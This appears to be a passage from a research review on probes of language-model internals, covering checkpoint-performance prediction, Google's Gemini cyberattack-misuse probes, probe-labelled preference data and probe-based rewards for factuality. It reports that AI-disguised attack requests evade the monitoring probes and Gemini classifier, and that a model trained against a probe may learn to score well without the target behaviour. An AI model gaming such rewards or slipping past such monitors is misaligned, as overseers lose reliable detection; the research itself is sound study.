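Zhu and colleagues suggested that developers could use probes to choose between checkpoints during training. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, using OLMo 3, whose developers publish many of its checkpoints. Their probe uses the model's representations of a question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly, rather than relating a few accuracies for each model.

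A checkpoint answered each training question eight times, and the label was the fraction of answers that were correct, so six correct answers gave a label of 0.75. The questions came from six benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming. The probe learned to predict the label before the model wrote any answer, which saves time because writing answers is the slow part of an evaluation.

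Their best probe is a small transformer that runs alongside the model and takes in the representations from every layer:

z_k = T_k(z_(k−1) + W_k h_k)

Here h_k stands for the model's representations at layer k, W_k is a matrix that converts them to the probe's smaller size, and T_k is one layer of the probe. A final step turns the last token's vector into a probability of success.

The table compares four methods on the 7-billion-parameter model after 800,000 training steps. AUROC here is the chance that a method ranks a question the model usually gets right above one it usually gets wrong.

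| Method | Average AUROC | Range over the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The model's loss on the question | 0.580 | 0.459–0.705 |
| Linear probes | 0.581 | 0.471–0.731 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.676 | 0.552–0.773 |
| Small transformer probe | 0.789 | 0.674–0.916 |

Liu and colleagues infer from the linear result that the relation between representations and success is highly nonlinear. But their linear method fits a regression at every layer and averages all the predictions, including those from uninformative layers. Choosing the best layer on validation data, as most researchers do, might have given a better score. The LoRA method is also not quite a probe, because the adapters change how the model processes the question.

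The transformer probe's performance dropped only slightly over the rest of training. A probe trained at step 200,000 had an average AUROC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the final one, while the LoRA method fell from 0.674 to 0.568. The transformer probe did about as well on two other models. A probe trained on an early checkpoint of Apertus, an open Swiss model, reached 0.743 on the final checkpoint, and one trained at step 100,000 of the larger OLMo 3 reached 0.747 at step 656,000.

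Testing a checkpoint took 0.05 hours with the probe and 0.78 hours with ordinary evaluation. However, training the probe took 2.5 hours and required labels from ordinary evaluation, which took another 5.9 hours to produce. Since the probe saves 0.73 hours per checkpoint, it saves time overall only from the twelfth checkpoint onward. The saving per checkpoint is much larger for a version of the model that reasons at length before answering, where the probe was about 232 times as fast, but collecting the labels for that version took 112 hours.

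#### Difficulty of the question or ability of the model

A probe can have a good AUROC without tracking the model's ability. Some questions are harder than others for any model, and a probe that had only learned to recognise hard questions would have a good AUROC at every checkpoint. Liu and colleagues take the stable AUROC as a sign that the link between representations and success is an invariant property of the model's architecture, but stable question difficulty would produce the same result. Comparing the probe with a classifier that is given only the question's text would help to separate the two explanations, but they do not make this comparison.

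Developers mostly want to know whether the average score is going up or down. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the weights of the 800,000-step checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Actual average score | Predicted average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.498 | 0.516 |
| Weaker noise | 0.459 | 0.504 |
| Stronger noise | 0.292 | 0.456 |

The stronger noise cut the actual score by 0.205, but the predicted score fell by only 0.060. With the weaker noise, the predicted drop was also less than a third of the actual drop. On the badly damaged checkpoint, the probe's AUROC was still 0.760, so it ranked the questions almost as well as before while greatly overestimating how many the model would get right. One would expect this from a probe that responds mainly to question difficulty and only partly to the model's state. Liu and colleagues more modestly describe the method as a warning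 signal for substantial damage that takes little compute.

A simpler way to save time is to run the ordinary evaluation on a small sample of the questions. Liu and colleagues calculate that if a developer tests 50 checkpoints, the probe uses about as much compute as evaluating a 2 per cent sample each time. When the model was working normally, the probe's estimate of the average on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, was off by 0.016 and the sample's by 0.032. But a sample with an error of around 0.03 would easily have revealed a fall of 0.2. A developer worried about sudden failures would do better with the sample, or with both methods.

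### Misuse probes in Gemini

In products, probes have mostly been used to monitor what users ask for. Kramár and colleagues developed probes at Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their results informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The task is hard because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For instance, someone studying security might reasonably ask how a past data breach worked.

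The researchers combined the kinds of mistake into one weighted error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and a filter that often interrupted ordinary users would be useless. The table gives percentages for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify each request.

| Classifier | False alarms, very long texts | Missed attacks, very long texts | Missed attacks, disguised by an AI | Weighted error |
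|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 0.5 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 1.2 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

The long texts can have up to a million tokens, most of them harmless computer code, so an average over all of them hides a short harmful request. The paper attributes the attention probe's trouble with long texts to false alarms, but at the threshold used here the probe raised no false alarms and missed most of the attacks. The rolling-window probe, which was trained only on shorter texts, takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. An ordinary attention probe that was also trained on long texts did slightly better, with a weighted error of 2.38 per cent, but training it took 22 times the resources.

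The rolling-window probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. The researchers also combined the two, using the probe's result for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. None of the methods was secure against deliberate evasion. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fifth of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

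Google's probes show that probing has a commercial use, but they did not change the model, so they fit Zhu and colleagues' description of probing as post hoc. A probe can affect how a model develops only if its output is used in training the model.

### Probes that label training data

Developers often train chat models by preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Collecting these labels is expensive. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) started with human labels for only 500 pairs and used a linear probe to label up to 50,000 more.

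The probe reads the last token's vector after each answer, from layers just past the middle of the model. The answer with the higher predicted probability of being preferred is labeled "chosen". Ordinary preference training then updates the model's weights using these labels.

The probes' labels are far from perfect. On HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, they matched the human labels 57 to 62 per cent of the time. This is near the practical limit, because people agree with one another on that dataset only about 63 per cent of the time. When asked directly which answer was better, models with up to 1 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but larger ones could beat the probe on some data. On the Nectar dataset, a 14-billion-parameter model chose correctly 89.9 per cent of the time when asked, compared with 75.3 per cent for a probe on a much smaller model.

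Galatolo and Beloucif tested whether the extra labels helped by comparing models trained on the probe's labels with models trained directly on the original 500 pairs. Another language model judged which gave the better answers to 500 prompts from HH-RLHF.

| Model | Probe's labels won, per cent | 500 human labels won, per cent | Ties, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 14 billion parameters | 47.0 | 28.6 | 24.4 |
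| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 38.0 | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 41.2 | 30.2 | 28.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 33.8 | 30.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | 27.6 | 30.4 | 42.0 |

The probe's labels clearly helped two of the five models, and the differences for the other three are small enough to be due to chance. When the competing method had 1,000 human labels, the probe's labels still did better on four of the five models, but when it had 2,500, they did worse on all five. Using the probe with 500 labels was therefore roughly as effective as using the competing method with 1,000 to 2,500.

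That is much less than the hundredfold saving in the paper's conclusion. The larger figure comes from comparisons with models trained on 50,000 human labels, and it depends heavily on the training method and on counting ties as successes. In one comparison, the probe's model "won or tied" 74 per cent of the time, but it won only 1 per cent, tied 73 per cent and lost 26 per cent. With DPO, the most common method of preference training, training on the 50,000 human labels gave clearly better results for all five models.

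A probe may be most useful where a language model makes a poor judge. Galatolo and Beloucif studied preferences from people in many countries. They found that the average representations of preferred and rejected answers were clearly separate in a pretrained Llama model, but much less so after its usual preference training. A probe on the pretrained model might therefore detect preferences that the finished chat model no longer distinguishes. Their test of training on these preferences was small and measured only how similar the outputs were to the preferred answers.

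### Probes as a source of reward

A probe can also score a model's answers during training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire did this to reduce false statements by the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They used reinforcement learning, which gives each of a model's answers a numerical reward and adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely.

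Checking facts is expensive because a strong model has to search the web for every claim. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro do this for a limited set of answers and trained attention probes to reproduce its judgments. One probe finds the factual claims in a text, and another estimates the probability that each is false. When that probability is high, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct the claim. Further probes then score the retraction or correction, and the reward is

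reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma model judges legibility and relevance. During training, the reward probes use representations from a frozen copy of that model as it processes text generated by the model being trained.

The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Of these 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which led it to make fewer false claims in what followed. The last 13 came from false claims that the model fixed or withdrew. Most of the improvement therefore depends on running the probes while the model writes, and reaching the full 58 per cent also requires choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The untrained model, with the same probes and inserted corrections,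 achieved a reduction of about 30 per cent.

The trained model made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not get its result by saying less. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro both supplied the probes' training labels and judged the final results, which weakens the evaluation because any mistakes it makes consistently would count in the system's favour. The researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

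Computing the probes' rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while the researchers estimate that having Gemini check every answer would have cost about $344,000. The probes also worked better than Gemma's own ratings for choosing among 256 corrections. When the system kept the correction Gemma rated highest on a scale from 1 to 10, the share of false claims it handled well was nearly 15 percentage points lower than with the probes.

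Training a model against a probe can make the probe less reliable, because the model may learn to get a high score without showing the behaviour the score is meant to measure.

There is also a practical obstacle to using probes this way in the largest models. The blog post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research on the subject, but predicts that frontier companies won't adopt the practice soon, because they would have to rework highly optimised training systems and would do so only for a large gain. One reader replied that it should be fairly easy to add after pretraining. Prasad and colleagues' experiment did take place after pretraining, but on a model small enough for an outside company to train.
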